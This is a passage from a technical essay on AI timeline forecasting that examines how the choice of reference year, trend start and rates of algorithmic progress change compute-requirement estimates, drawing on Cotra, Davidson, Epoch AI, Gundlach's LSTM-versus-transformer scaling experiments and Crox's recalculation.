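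The same formula gives different values of k for different targets. To reach a capability of 100, a developer needs 10 units of compute whether A is 10 or 1,000, so k is 1. To reach a capability of one million, the developer needs 100,000 units with the worse algorithms (A = 10) and 1,000 with the better ones (A = 1,000), so k is 100. Measuring k only at the lower target would not show this difference.

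Cunningham and colleagues also point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were doing large runs. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for methods that made better use of small runs. The measured value of k may therefore partly reflect how much hardware researchers had.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers that use only part of the network for each word and are trained with more compute each year. The efficiency advantage of these models grows by about 63% a year over LSTMs, a recurrent design common before the transformer, but stays at a factor of two over ordinary transformers.

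*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of past models, provides some evidence for using one multiplier. It also tried letting algorithms change how steeply performance improves with scale. The fitted changes were very small, and nearly all the progress still came from improvements that left the steepness unchanged, so the study's main model omits these changes. This evidence is limited because later models also tended to use more compute, which makes it hard to tell whether an advantage grew because time passed or because the runs got larger.

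### When the older method never reaches the target

Moving the reference year back can also place it before a necessary breakthrough. If the methods of 2015 could never have reached transformative AI, R is infinite in 2015 FLOP and k does not exist, which is the difficulty Kosoy raised about 2020 FLOP. A forecast based on 2015 would then give no date, even though one based on 2020 might give 2028.

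That wouldn't change what developers could train in 2028. It would only mean that 2015 FLOP were the wrong unit for describing it.

Moving the reference year forward is safer because researchers rarely forget methods. If the methods of 2020 could reach the target, those of 2023 could too. A forecaster who only wants a date should therefore prefer a recent reference year. But a finite requirement in 2023 FLOP is no evidence that the methods of 2015 could have reached the target, and people who ask about feasibility often want to know whether they could.

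### The requirement after the fact

Suppose that a company trains transformative AI in 2030 with 10^28 physical FLOP. To convert that figure to 2020 FLOP, we would also need to know how much algorithms had improved since 2020, and multiply 10^28 by that factor. The table does this for three yearly rates of algorithmic progress, using 2020 and two other reference years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | In 2025 FLOP | In 2020 FLOP | In 2015 FLOP |
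|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold | 4 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^29 | 9 × 10^29 |
| 3-fold | 2 × 10^30 | 6 × 10^32 | 10^35 |
| 6-fold | 8 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^35 | 5 × 10^39 |

The lowest rate is close to Cotra's assumption, the middle one is Epoch AI's estimate as reported by Astral Codex Ten, and the highest comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The choice of rate changes the requirement in 2020 FLOP by more than six orders of magnitude.

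This makes it hard to say who was right about 2020. At the lowest rate, the 2030 run would make Cotra's median of 10^35 FLOP look half a million times too high, but at the highest rate it would look six times too low. Kokotajlo was 90% sure that 10^35 FLOP would have been enough. The run would easily be consistent with his view at the middle rate, but would exceed his limit at the highest.

The conversion also assumes that people in 2020 would have followed the same route as the company in 2030. Cotra's definition lets an imaginary team in 2020 choose the cheapest plan it can find, which might differ from the company's. So even with a perfect conversion rate, we could not calculate the exact requirement from the actual run.

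A compute requirement therefore depends partly on the conversion rate and means little without it. If one forecaster says 10^33 and another says 10^36, they may still agree about how large the training run in 2030 will be, if the second also expects faster algorithmic progress.

The answer also depends on how the requirement was estimated. Cotra estimated it largely by comparing 2020 designs with the brain, so someone who raises the rate of progress after 2020 can keep the requirement fixed and accept an earlier date. But another forecaster might judge that 2026 models need a hundred times more effective compute, and convert that target back into 2020 FLOP. If this forecaster then learns that algorithms improved faster between 2020 and 2026, the requirement rises by the same factor as the multiplier, so the date stays the same unless the expected rate after 2026 also changes.

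A recent reference year leaves less room for disagreement of this kind. The highest requirement in the table is about 1,700 times the lowest in 2025 FLOP, three million times in 2020 FLOP and five billion times in 2015 FLOP. If we continued the sixfold rate back to 2012, the run would be equivalent to about 10^42 FLOP, more than Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution. That might mean the methods of 2012 were extremely inefficient, or only that a rate estimated from recent models does not apply so far back.

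### Where the trend line starts

A forecaster also has to choose which years to extrapolate from. This choice is easy to confuse with the reference year, but it can change the forecast date enormously.

In a comment on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Abram Demski did not see how Kokotajlo's conclusion about dates could be so independent of the choice of trend. On the "AI and Compute" trend, the largest training runs had been growing about tenfold a year, so an increase of twelve orders of magnitude was equivalent to 12 years of growth. On the older trend in the essay's own graph, compute had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in five decades, so the same increase would take 75 years. Counting from 2016, when Kokotajlo's scenario begins, the same compute requirement would be met in 2028 on the first trend and in 2091 on the second.

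Kokotajlo replied that nobody should simply extend the fast trend. He said it had been too fast to last, as people had pointed out at the time, and its recent halt was no surprise. He expected something like the older trend, which he put at two orders of magnitude per decade, plus extra spending as developers got close to AGI. He mostly deferred to Cotra on how quickly computing would get cheaper, but was less sure that spending would take decades to reach a trillion dollars, and thought it might do so by 2030. If eight more orders of magnitude were enough with the ideas of 2020, he expected transformative AI by 2030.

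This is a better answer than choosing one of the two lines, because prices and budgets grow for different reasons and have different limits. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson estimates that the largest training runs had grown by about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year over the previous decade, with about 0.5 from higher spending and 0.1 from cheaper computing. At the combined rate, twelve orders of magnitude would take 20 years. Better algorithms added another 0.4 a year to effective compute, which brings the time back down to 12 years. But half of this growth came from spending, which can't grow faster than the economy forever.

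Astral Codex Ten identifies two breaks in AI trends. At one of them, around 2010, the size of training runs began to grow much faster. A line fitted across that break describes neither period well, and someone who fitted a line in 2009 could not have known a break was coming. Cotra's forecast came a decade later and already took the faster growth into account.

The second break came around 2024, in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. It had estimated that this length was doubling every 109 days since 2024, and revised the figure to 89 days after changing its set of test tasks. Both estimates cover the same years, so the trend can depend on the choice of tasks as well as the starting date.

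Other measures show a similar break at slightly different times. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024, while progress on METR's measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the best scores had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The best scores among models without reasoning had risen by 6 points a year. A gain of 42 points would take three years at the faster rate and seven at the slower one.

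However, Epoch AI found no break in one of the four measures it examined, a programming test called WeirdML. A single straight line fitted the test's results best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not focused on training for such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

The 2010 break affects C(t) directly, but it's less clear how to treat the 2024 break. Capability can rise faster because training runs grow faster, because algorithms improve faster, or because models use more computation for each answer, which doesn't count as training compute. Anyone who starts a trend in 2024 therefore has to say which quantity sped up and why it should keep growing at the new pace.

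### Where takeoff starts

Davidson's model has a different kind of arbitrary starting point. "Takeoff", the last stretch before AGI, begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson admits in the report for Open Philanthropy that this figure is fairly arbitrary. A threshold of 5% seemed too low because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might reach it, and 50% seemed too high because AI might already be close to transformative by then. Automating 20% of tasks would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year, since about half of the world's $100 trillion output pays for human labour.

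Choosing a different starting percentage changes the length of takeoff but not the date of full automation, when it ends. As a rough illustration, suppose AI gains tasks evenly over the four orders of magnitude of effective compute that Davidson puts between 20% and 100%. In Davidson's simplest calculation, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year without help from AI. Takeoff would then last eight years starting from 20%, five from 50% and nine and a half from 5%.

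In the slides, Davidson responds to the objection by dropping the starting percentage and counting back from full automation. The table gives each quantity's median doubling time in years.

| Years before full automation | Computing per dollar | Software | World economic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Software efficiency takes nearly three years to double a decade before the end, but only about ten weeks in the final year. This answers the objection quite well, because the acceleration appears whether one measures from 5% or 20%. However, the table does not give the length of takeoff from any other percentage, and its rows do not describe a single simulated future, because Davidson calculated each median separately. World output also probably grows too fast in the table, because people in the model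 use new AI without delay.

Other choices affect the length of takeoff. The median takeoff is about three years for tasks in the whole economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research alone. When Davidson lowered the median compute requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median for the whole economy fell to 1.7 years.

Davidson also assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's potential when it can automate about 6% of tasks, and that spending then grows faster. Unlike the 20%, which only marks a point on the timeline, the 6% affects the date itself because it determines when spending speeds up.

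### What an earlier or later year would mean

If someone changes the reference year from 2020 to 2012 only to count in 2012 FLOP, the forecast date should stay the same. If it moves, they have either made a mistake in the conversion or changed their mind about how good the older methods were.

Someone who says a trend should start in 2012 is predicting which past growth will continue. That choice can move the forecast by decades, and they need a reason to think that the causes of growth since 2012 will last. With a measure such as Davidson's, an earlier start may make takeoff longer without bringing its end closer.

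They might also mean that people in 2012 already knew enough to build transformative AI with enough computing power. That could be false even if the same claim about 2020 is true, because researchers invented the transformer in between. We need evidence about how the older methods scale to settle the 2012 claim, even if we change the unit or find a better-fitting trend.

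## Whether older algorithms could match newer ones with more compute

Nobody has run the methods of 2012 or 1990 on a trillion times more compute, so we have only indirect evidence of how well they would have worked. Researchers have compared the published results of old and new models, retrained small versions of old designs, and extended the resulting curves to larger scales. Their answers depend heavily on whether they assume a new method's advantage stays the same as training runs grow.

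### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known comparison of published results is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues. It covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 whose training compute spanned more than eight orders of magnitude. Researchers had tested each model on a standard collection of text and recorded its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word.

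The analysis starts from an established formula for the loss of a transformer:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, so a later model is treated as if it were larger and trained on more text. The growth rates that best fit the data measure how quickly better algorithms substitute for compute.

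The conference version of the study reports a median halving time of 7.5 months, across the various formulas tried, for the compute needed to reach a given loss. At that rate, the gain from 2014 to 2023 is about 22,000-fold. Later writers often quote the figure for 2012 to 2023.

Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their data, which isn't surprising, because nobody trained early language models with huge amounts of compute. The fitted rate implies a 22,000-fold gain only if it holds for all nine years and at every scale.

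Ho returned to this assumption two years later in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. On a graph of capability against training compute, the 2024 study treats a better algorithm as moving the line left without changing its slope. If the new algorithm's line is steeper than the old one's, its advantage grows as developers use more compute.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) applies this to transformers. If their advantage over older networks grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025 only because the models got larger, the 2024 method would still count that growth as algorithmic progress. One reader objected that the data include models of different sizes from the same years, which should let the method separate size from date. In principle it should, but size and date are closely correlated in the data.

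The assumption strongly affects the study's estimate for the transformer. Ho and colleagues added a term to their model under which the transformer reduces loss by the same proportion at every size. They estimated that an older network would need 7.2 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^25 FLOP, and 6.6 times as much at 10^22. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had earlier compared two systems directly on English-to-French translation, and found that a 2014 network needed 61 times as much compute as a 2017 transformer to do equally well.

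### Retraining the old designs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained models to find the source of the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much extra compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the gains were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from moving normalisation earlier in each layer. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. A newer procedure for adjusting the parameters gave a 1.67-fold gain over plain gradient descent, and a better way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain. Changes to the schedule that controls how fast a network learns made less than 5% difference.

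Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate results for four of the newer components and expected the four together to make a transformer 3.55 times as efficient. When they reverted all four at once, the difference was only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing one component at a time therefore tends to exaggerate progress.

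Moving from the older LSTM design to a modern transformer improved compute efficiency 7.9-fold at this small scale. Estimates from other studies add perhaps another 2-fold from using only part of the network for each word, 3-fold from better data and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

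Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar result from separate tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that help at small scales gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. One of them, FlashAttention, mainly reduces time on the chip rather than the number of operations, so the gain measured in FLOP was probably smaller.

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the missing gain appears only in larger runs. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate for each design. They estimated that a loss of 1.9 was unavoidable and fitted a curve to how fast each design reduced the rest.

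| Design | Fitted exponent | Fall in avoidable loss with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14.3% |
| Transformer in the style of 2017 | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 19.3% |

Moving from the LSTM to the transformer changed the slope considerably, while six years of refinements to the transformer barely changed it. The difference between 14.3% and 18.5% compounds with every further tenfold increase in compute, so its effect is larger than it first looks.

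### How the gain grows with compute

Let the avoidable loss be a × C^(−p) for an old method and b × C^(−q) for a new one, where C is training compute and q is the larger exponent. If the new model uses C FLOP, the old one needs an amount C_old that satisfies

a × C_old^(−p) = b × C^(−q)

Solving for C_old gives

C_old = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p)

The compute-equivalent gain is the number of times more compute the old method needs, or C_old divided by C:

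G = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

When the two exponents are equal, the final power, q/p − 1, is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. Effective compute works as intended in this case. When q is larger than p, the gain grows with compute. For the LSTM and the 2017-style transformer, q/p − 1 is about 0.33, so the gain roughly doubles each time compute rises tenfold.

The gains Forethought reports agree well with this. An LSTM needs about 6 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, and about 28 times as much to match one trained with 10^17 FLOP. The multiple therefore rises 2.16-fold for each tenfold increase in the transformer's training compute.

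Gundlach and colleagues identified one other improvement whose benefit depends strongly on scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. At large scales their rule makes the model too big and gives it too little text, and in 2022 the researchers behind a model called Chinchilla corrected it. *On the Origin* calculates that the mistake had little effect at 10^20 FLOP but made training 3.7 times less efficient at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the study's figure for a 2023 run.

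At that 2023 scale, the total gain is roughly

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The ICML 2026 abstract gives a total gain of 6,930-fold, which the researchers have since revised down. The share of the gain that depends on scale has changed much less, from 91% in an early MIT FutureTech summary, which used a larger training run, to 88% in the revised paper. Because the gains multiply, these percentages are shares of the orders of magnitude gained.

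The revised total is within a factor of 6.5 of 22,000, but this is weaker confirmation than it sounds. An error of up to 25% in the difference between the exponents, in either direction, could put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. The experiments give stronger support to the conclusion that most of the gain came from two changes whose value grew with scale.

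### GPT-2 with an LSTM

We can now estimate how much compute an LSTM would need to match GPT-2. A transformer needed about 10^21 FLOP, four orders of magnitude above the 10^17 at which the gain was 28. If the gain keeps growing 2.16-fold per order of magnitude, it reaches

28 × 2.16^4 ≈ 600

The table extends the same calculation to other training runs.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM | LSTM's compute (FLOP) |
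|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 | 6 × 10^15 |
| 10^17 | 28 | 3 × 10^18 |
| 10^21 (GPT-2) | 600 | 6 × 10^23 |
| 10^23 (GPT-3) | 3,000 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 10^30 | 600,000 | 6 × 10^35 |

By this estimate, an LSTM as good as GPT-2 would have taken several times as much compute to train as GPT-3. BlueGene/L could have trained GPT-2 in 41 days but would have needed about 67 years to train the LSTM. So the hardware of 2005 was probably not enough to match GPT-2 with the recurrent networks of the time.

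In Yudkowsky's backtest, Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress implied that older algorithms could match GPT-2 with about twice its compute. The LSTM estimate is about 600 times GPT-2's compute, or 300 times the backtest's figure, which suggests he was right to doubt that figure. At Cotra's rate, a 600-fold gain should have taken 18 to 28 years, but the transformer came out only two years before GPT-2.

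The estimate relies on a long extrapolation. As Epoch AI points out, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so only the first row of the table lies within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested for both designs. Matching GPT-2 would take an LSTM run almost seven orders of magnitude larger than any they ran. Changing the difference between the fitted exponents by 25% moves the estimate from 600 to between about 150 and 3,000.

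Other errors could push the estimate either way. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs, and better settings might make them more efficient. GPT-2 also predates the Chinchilla correction, so an LSTM with a better balance of model size and training data might need only half as much compute as the table gives. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* notes that recurrent networks may compare worse on longer ones. The largest risk is that the LSTM's loss levels off above GPT-2's, because the fitted curve assumes that it doesn't.

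Kosoy asked whether an old algorithm could match a new one at all. The LSTM experiments suggest that it could, at least over the range tested, with a large and growing but finite amount of compute. They provide no evidence about Yudkowsky's other example, playing Go at a professional level with the methods of 2006.

Cotra's answer that somewhat more compute would have been enough may still be right, because under her definition of the compute requirement, a team that started early in 2017 could have discovered the transformer itself. The factor of 600 applies only if the team has to keep using LSTMs. But if the team can discover new algorithms, the result measures its inventiveness as well as the old algorithm.

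### Holding compute fixed

If most of the improvement in algorithms depends on scale, a laboratory that never enlarged its training runs would have missed most of it. Forethought compared such a laboratory with one whose runs grew along with the industry's largest, using the figures in *On the Origin* before their latest revision. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient for the laboratory that scaled up, but 155 times more efficient for one that stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer.

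The difference has less effect on the doubling time, because 21,400 is about 14 doublings and 155 is about seven. Efficiency doubled roughly every 7 months at the growing scale and every 13 months at the fixed one. Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, also found fairly slow progress, about 1.6-fold a year, when data and model size stay the same.

These results suggest that older methods come closest to newer ones on small problems. An older method can match a modern transformer trained with 10^18 FLOP by using at most a few hundred times as much compute. But transformative AI is presumably a large problem, so the gap would be far wider.

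The gain from more recent designs may also depend on scale. A mixture-of-experts model contains many specialised subnetworks and uses only a few of them for each word, so it can be large without using much compute per word. Gundlach and colleagues counted this as a 2-fold gain that does not depend on scale, after reviewing comparisons that mostly found less. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain increased with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10^20.

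The two studies can hardly both be right about the size of the gain, since the larger gain comes from the smaller run. But if they are right that the gain grows with scale, the ordinary transformers of 2020 are also falling further behind their successors as training runs get larger. A forecaster who counts in 2020 FLOP would then face the same conversion problem that arises between 2012 and 2020.

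### What else improved

Byrnes accepts the main finding of *On the Origin* and tries to account for everything that improved after the transformer. By his estimate, changes to the learning algorithm itself have added less than 10-fold since 2018. That includes 2-fold or 3-fold from mixture-of-experts models and less than 1.5-fold from five smaller refinements. He puts the other improvements into separate groups:

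- methods that let models handle much longer texts, which he considers important but cannot quantify
- engineering that uses chips more fully, which has a ceiling because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity
- better training data
- new kinds of training, such as learning from human feedback, that add abilities instead of saving compute

Byrnes checks his account against Karpathy's model that beat GPT-2 and cost $73 to train, 600 times less than GPT-2. He suggests that the saving could consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from data. These factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them to show that his account could fit, and he says he has no experience of training language models. A critic listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, one of which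 alone may give a 2-fold gain. Gundlach replied that most of these came after 2023, when their study period ended.

Data is the most important item on the list for our question, because an old algorithm can learn from new data. Epoch AI's article argues that better data may account for much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. If progress were 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that differences in design could explain a gain that large. Developers now filter their training text heavily, pay experts to write more of it, and train models on the output of better models. In an early example of this last technique, the small model DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

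If data explains much of the progress, 2012 methods trained on 2026 data could do better than the LSTM curve suggests. But someone in 2012 could not have bought all of that data, because much of it comes from models that did not exist yet. A large role for data would therefore support the claim that an old algorithm could have worked more than the claim that people at the time could have made it work.

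### Rebuilding a network from 1989

In 2022, Karpathy rebuilt and retrained a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to recognise handwritten digits from American postcodes. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on the original workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank images from a later collection to the same size. His copy got 82 of 2,007 test images wrong, compared with 102 for the original. He then added modern techniques without enlarging the network or its training set:

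| Version | Test errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 method | 82 | 4.09% |
| Modern loss function | 87 | 4.38% |
| And a modern optimiser | 72 | 3.59% |
| And slightly shifted copies of the images | 43 | 2.19% |
| And dropout, with a simpler activation function | 32 | 1.59% |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't simply memorise the examples. The final version made about 60% fewer errors and took nearly four times as long to train.

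Karpathy also tried to improve the old method without new ideas. Running it for longer on the same images did not help much. With 50,000 images and 100 passes through them, the 1989 method reached an error rate of 2.74%. This took about 30 times as much training compute as the original run and closed a little over half the gap to the modern version. Using the modern techniques with the larger set of images reduced the rate to 1.25%.

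This test is unusually valuable because it directly measures how an old method performs with more resources, but it used a tiny network and a task that is trivial for modern systems. It also kept the old network at its original size. Karpathy noted that some modern techniques, such as connections that let a signal skip layers, only become useful in much larger networks. If he had enlarged the 1989 network a millionfold without them, it might have been much harder to train.

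Most other reruns instead measure how little compute a new method needs to match an old result. Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44. If the gain from newer methods grows with scale, the gain measured at AlexNet's level of performance is a poor guide to how much compute AlexNet's methods would need to match the best current systems.

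Johannes Fichte and colleagues compared hardware and software progress outside machine learning, using programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. *Algorithmic progress in language models* recounts that they ran programs from 2019 on hardware from about 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems. On the problems tested, twenty years of better hardware could make up for twenty years of missing software improvements. Nobody has done a comparable test with a 1999 neural network on a language task.

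### The same loss, different abilities

All the estimates for language models so far are based on loss. Two models with the same loss can have different abilities, because loss is an average over every word in the text, and most words do not require much reasoning to predict. An LSTM might predict ordinary sentences as well as GPT-2 and still be worse at using a detail from several pages earlier. The factor of 600 therefore applies to matching GPT-2's predictions, and matching its abilities could take more compute.

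This problem has become more serious as developers have come to rely on training whose effects loss does not capture. To improve a model's reasoning, they use a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming problems, and successful attempts are reinforced. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as using 10 times more compute in ordinary text-prediction training would, although reasoning models also cost more to run.

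Forethought gives several reasons to think that reinforcement learning on reasoning works very poorly, or not at all, below a certain scale. The training reinforces successes, so a model must already be able to solve some of the problems. Small models also seem to lack the varied behaviour the training needs, and they stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Nobody has measured how the gain from this training changes with compute, and Forethought considers its evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

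If there is such a threshold, an old algorithm would have to reach it by text prediction alone before it could benefit from the new training. The growing gap in the table would also apply to the compute needed to get there. A small test of reinforcement learning on an old network could then fail completely, even though the combination might have worked at a scale nobody could afford.

### What this means for 2012, 2017 and 2020

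The evidence suggests that the methods of 2012 would need much more compute to match later ones, but it does not rule out that transformative AI was feasible with them in principle. Suppose transformative AI needs 10^30 FLOP with a 2017-style transformer. If text-prediction loss were all that mattered, an LSTM would need about 6 × 10^35 FLOP, which is beyond Kokotajlo's limit of 10^35. Someone could therefore consistently believe that the methods of 2020 would have sufficed within his limit but those of 2012 would not.

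A claim about the methods of 2017 should specify the month, because researchers published the transformer in the middle of that year. By the estimate above, the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell about 600-fold then. A forecaster who estimates the efficiency of 2017 methods from a smooth yearly rate would miss this jump and could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

For anyone who expects transformers to be enough, 2020 is a better choice, since it comes after the only architecture change that altered the slope in the experiments. However, developers in 2020 still had Kaplan's rule for model size. According to the approximation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, following that rule literally at 10^30 FLOP would waste compute by a factor of about 10,000. But correcting it only changes how large a model is and how long it trains. Shah's version of the claim about 2020 allows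 researchers to tune such settings, and a team with that much compute would probably have noticed the mistake quickly.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning is harder to classify. Researchers knew the basic technique well before 2020, but they had not made it work for general reasoning in language models. If transformative AI requires it, whether 2020 is early enough depends on whether applying the technique to reasoning counts as engineering or as a new method.

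Assigning methods to years also assumes that all developers had the same methods in a given year. A commenter on Byrnes's article pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes suspected that DeepMind had better data, including about 20 times as much text from books. Either way, the best methods of 2021 were better than some of those used in 2023.

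The case for an early year is strongest if researchers can keep inventing algorithms. Christiano argued in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given a big budget and all of 2017's tools and data except its AI, could plausibly come close to the state of the art within three years. Forethought's analysis gives this some support. At 10^15 FLOP a transformer is only about six times better than an LSTM, so a researcher who tried a clumsy version might have dismissed it. With enough compute, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by too much to overlook.

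## How estimates of algorithmic progress moved the forecast dates

Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, a gain of 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year. Most researchers who have measured the rate since then put it at 3-fold or more a year. Cotra had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model, and said so in the report.

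### Where the slow rate came from

Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's study of six leading image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of roughly 1.7-fold a year.

Cotra had two other sources, according to a passage of the report that Astral Codex Ten quotes. One showed that the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on unchanged hardware halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. The other was an earlier survey of six fields by Katja Grace, which Christiano thought showed halving times of 13 to 36 months.

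Cotra chose the slow end of this range. Researchers had been working on narrow tasks with clear scores, which they could optimise directly. They couldn't do that for a transformative model because nobody had trained one, so any savings in compute would have to carry over from other tasks. Such a model might also need separate progress on vision, language and movement. Cotra added that the size of the adjustment was largely a judgement call and that some readers would prefer to adjust in the other direction.

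The adjustment from 1.7-fold down to 1.35-fold accounts for less than a third of the gap between Cotra's rate and 3-fold, measured in orders of magnitude. The rest was already there in the image-recognition data. Alexander's explanation in Astral Codex Ten is that matching AlexNet was easy by 2019 and researchers had already found most of the large savings, while tasks at the frontier had far more room for improvement. If that is right, Cotra adjusted in the wrong direction by treating a harder task as a reason to expect slower progress.

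Forecasters who considered the question in 2022 did no better. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a tournament that year with 169 participants, 80 of them "superforecasters", people with unusually good records. One question asked how far training efficiency on AlexNet's task would improve by 2024 and 2030, and others covered hardware prices and spending. Cotra's model gave about a 46% chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050 with her own inputs, but 35% by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs. Cotra meanwhile moved the other way in August 2022, bringing her median forward from 2050 to 2040.

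### Crox's recalculation

In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model, the version of Cotra's forecast in which AI speeds up its own development. With its original settings, the model's central date for AI that could do all economically useful tasks was about 2040. Astral Codex Ten reports that Crox entered Epoch AI's measurements of recent growth and got a central date of 2030.

Crox actually changed two things, and each had a large effect by itself:

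| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| A lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox arrived at the lower requirement by guessing that the best systems of late 2024, which he put at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model has six orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them. Starting from 2.5% leaves a little over five, so Crox put full automation at 2 × 10^32 FLOP (with 2022 as the reference year), compared with Davidson's 10^36.

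Crox considered this the more debatable change, and it seems hard to check closely. He thought the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. He also worked out three scenarios. In the aggressive one, compute and algorithms kept growing at their current rates, and full automation came in 2026. The other two allowed for a slowdown, with full automation in 2027 or 2028 in the central scenario and 2035 in the conservative one. The mean date was 2030.

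So the new growth rates account for only about half of the shift in the forecast dates. The rest depends on a claim about how close the models of 2024 already were to transformative AI.

### Two versions of the same comparison

Crox and Alexander both compare the forecast growth of effective compute with the growth Epoch AI measured, but they give different numbers. Crox puts the forecast at 2.5-fold a year and the measured growth at about 12-fold. Alexander puts them at 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold. Splitting each figure into its factors shows where the two comparisons differ.

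| Yearly growth | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crox, forecast | about 2 | about 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Crox, measured | 4 to 5 | 3 | about 12 |
| Alexander, forecast | about 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Alexander, measured | 3.6 | 3 | 10.7 |

The two agree almost exactly about algorithms. Their measured totals differ because Crox took Epoch AI's headline figure for the growth of training runs, while Alexander multiplied separate estimates for spending, prices and the length of a run, which come to slightly less. (The figure 3.6 appears twice in Alexander's comparison by coincidence.)

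The forecast totals differ because they describe different forecasts. Crox's 2.5-fold figure comes from the default settings of Davidson's interactive model, before investors recognize AI's potential. In those settings, world output grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on computing grows 19%, and the share of computing used for training grows 55%. Together these multiply to 1.9, and slowly improving hardware raises the product to about 2. Alexander's 3.6-fold is a joint figure for Cotra and Davidson. No single rate describes Cotra's forecast well, because it had spending rise about fourfold a year until 2025 and 1.4-fold a year after that.

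The share of the gap between forecast and measurement that algorithms account for depends on the version used. In orders of magnitude, it is about three quarters in Alexander's numbers but only a little over half in Crox's.

### How far the rate alone moves the date

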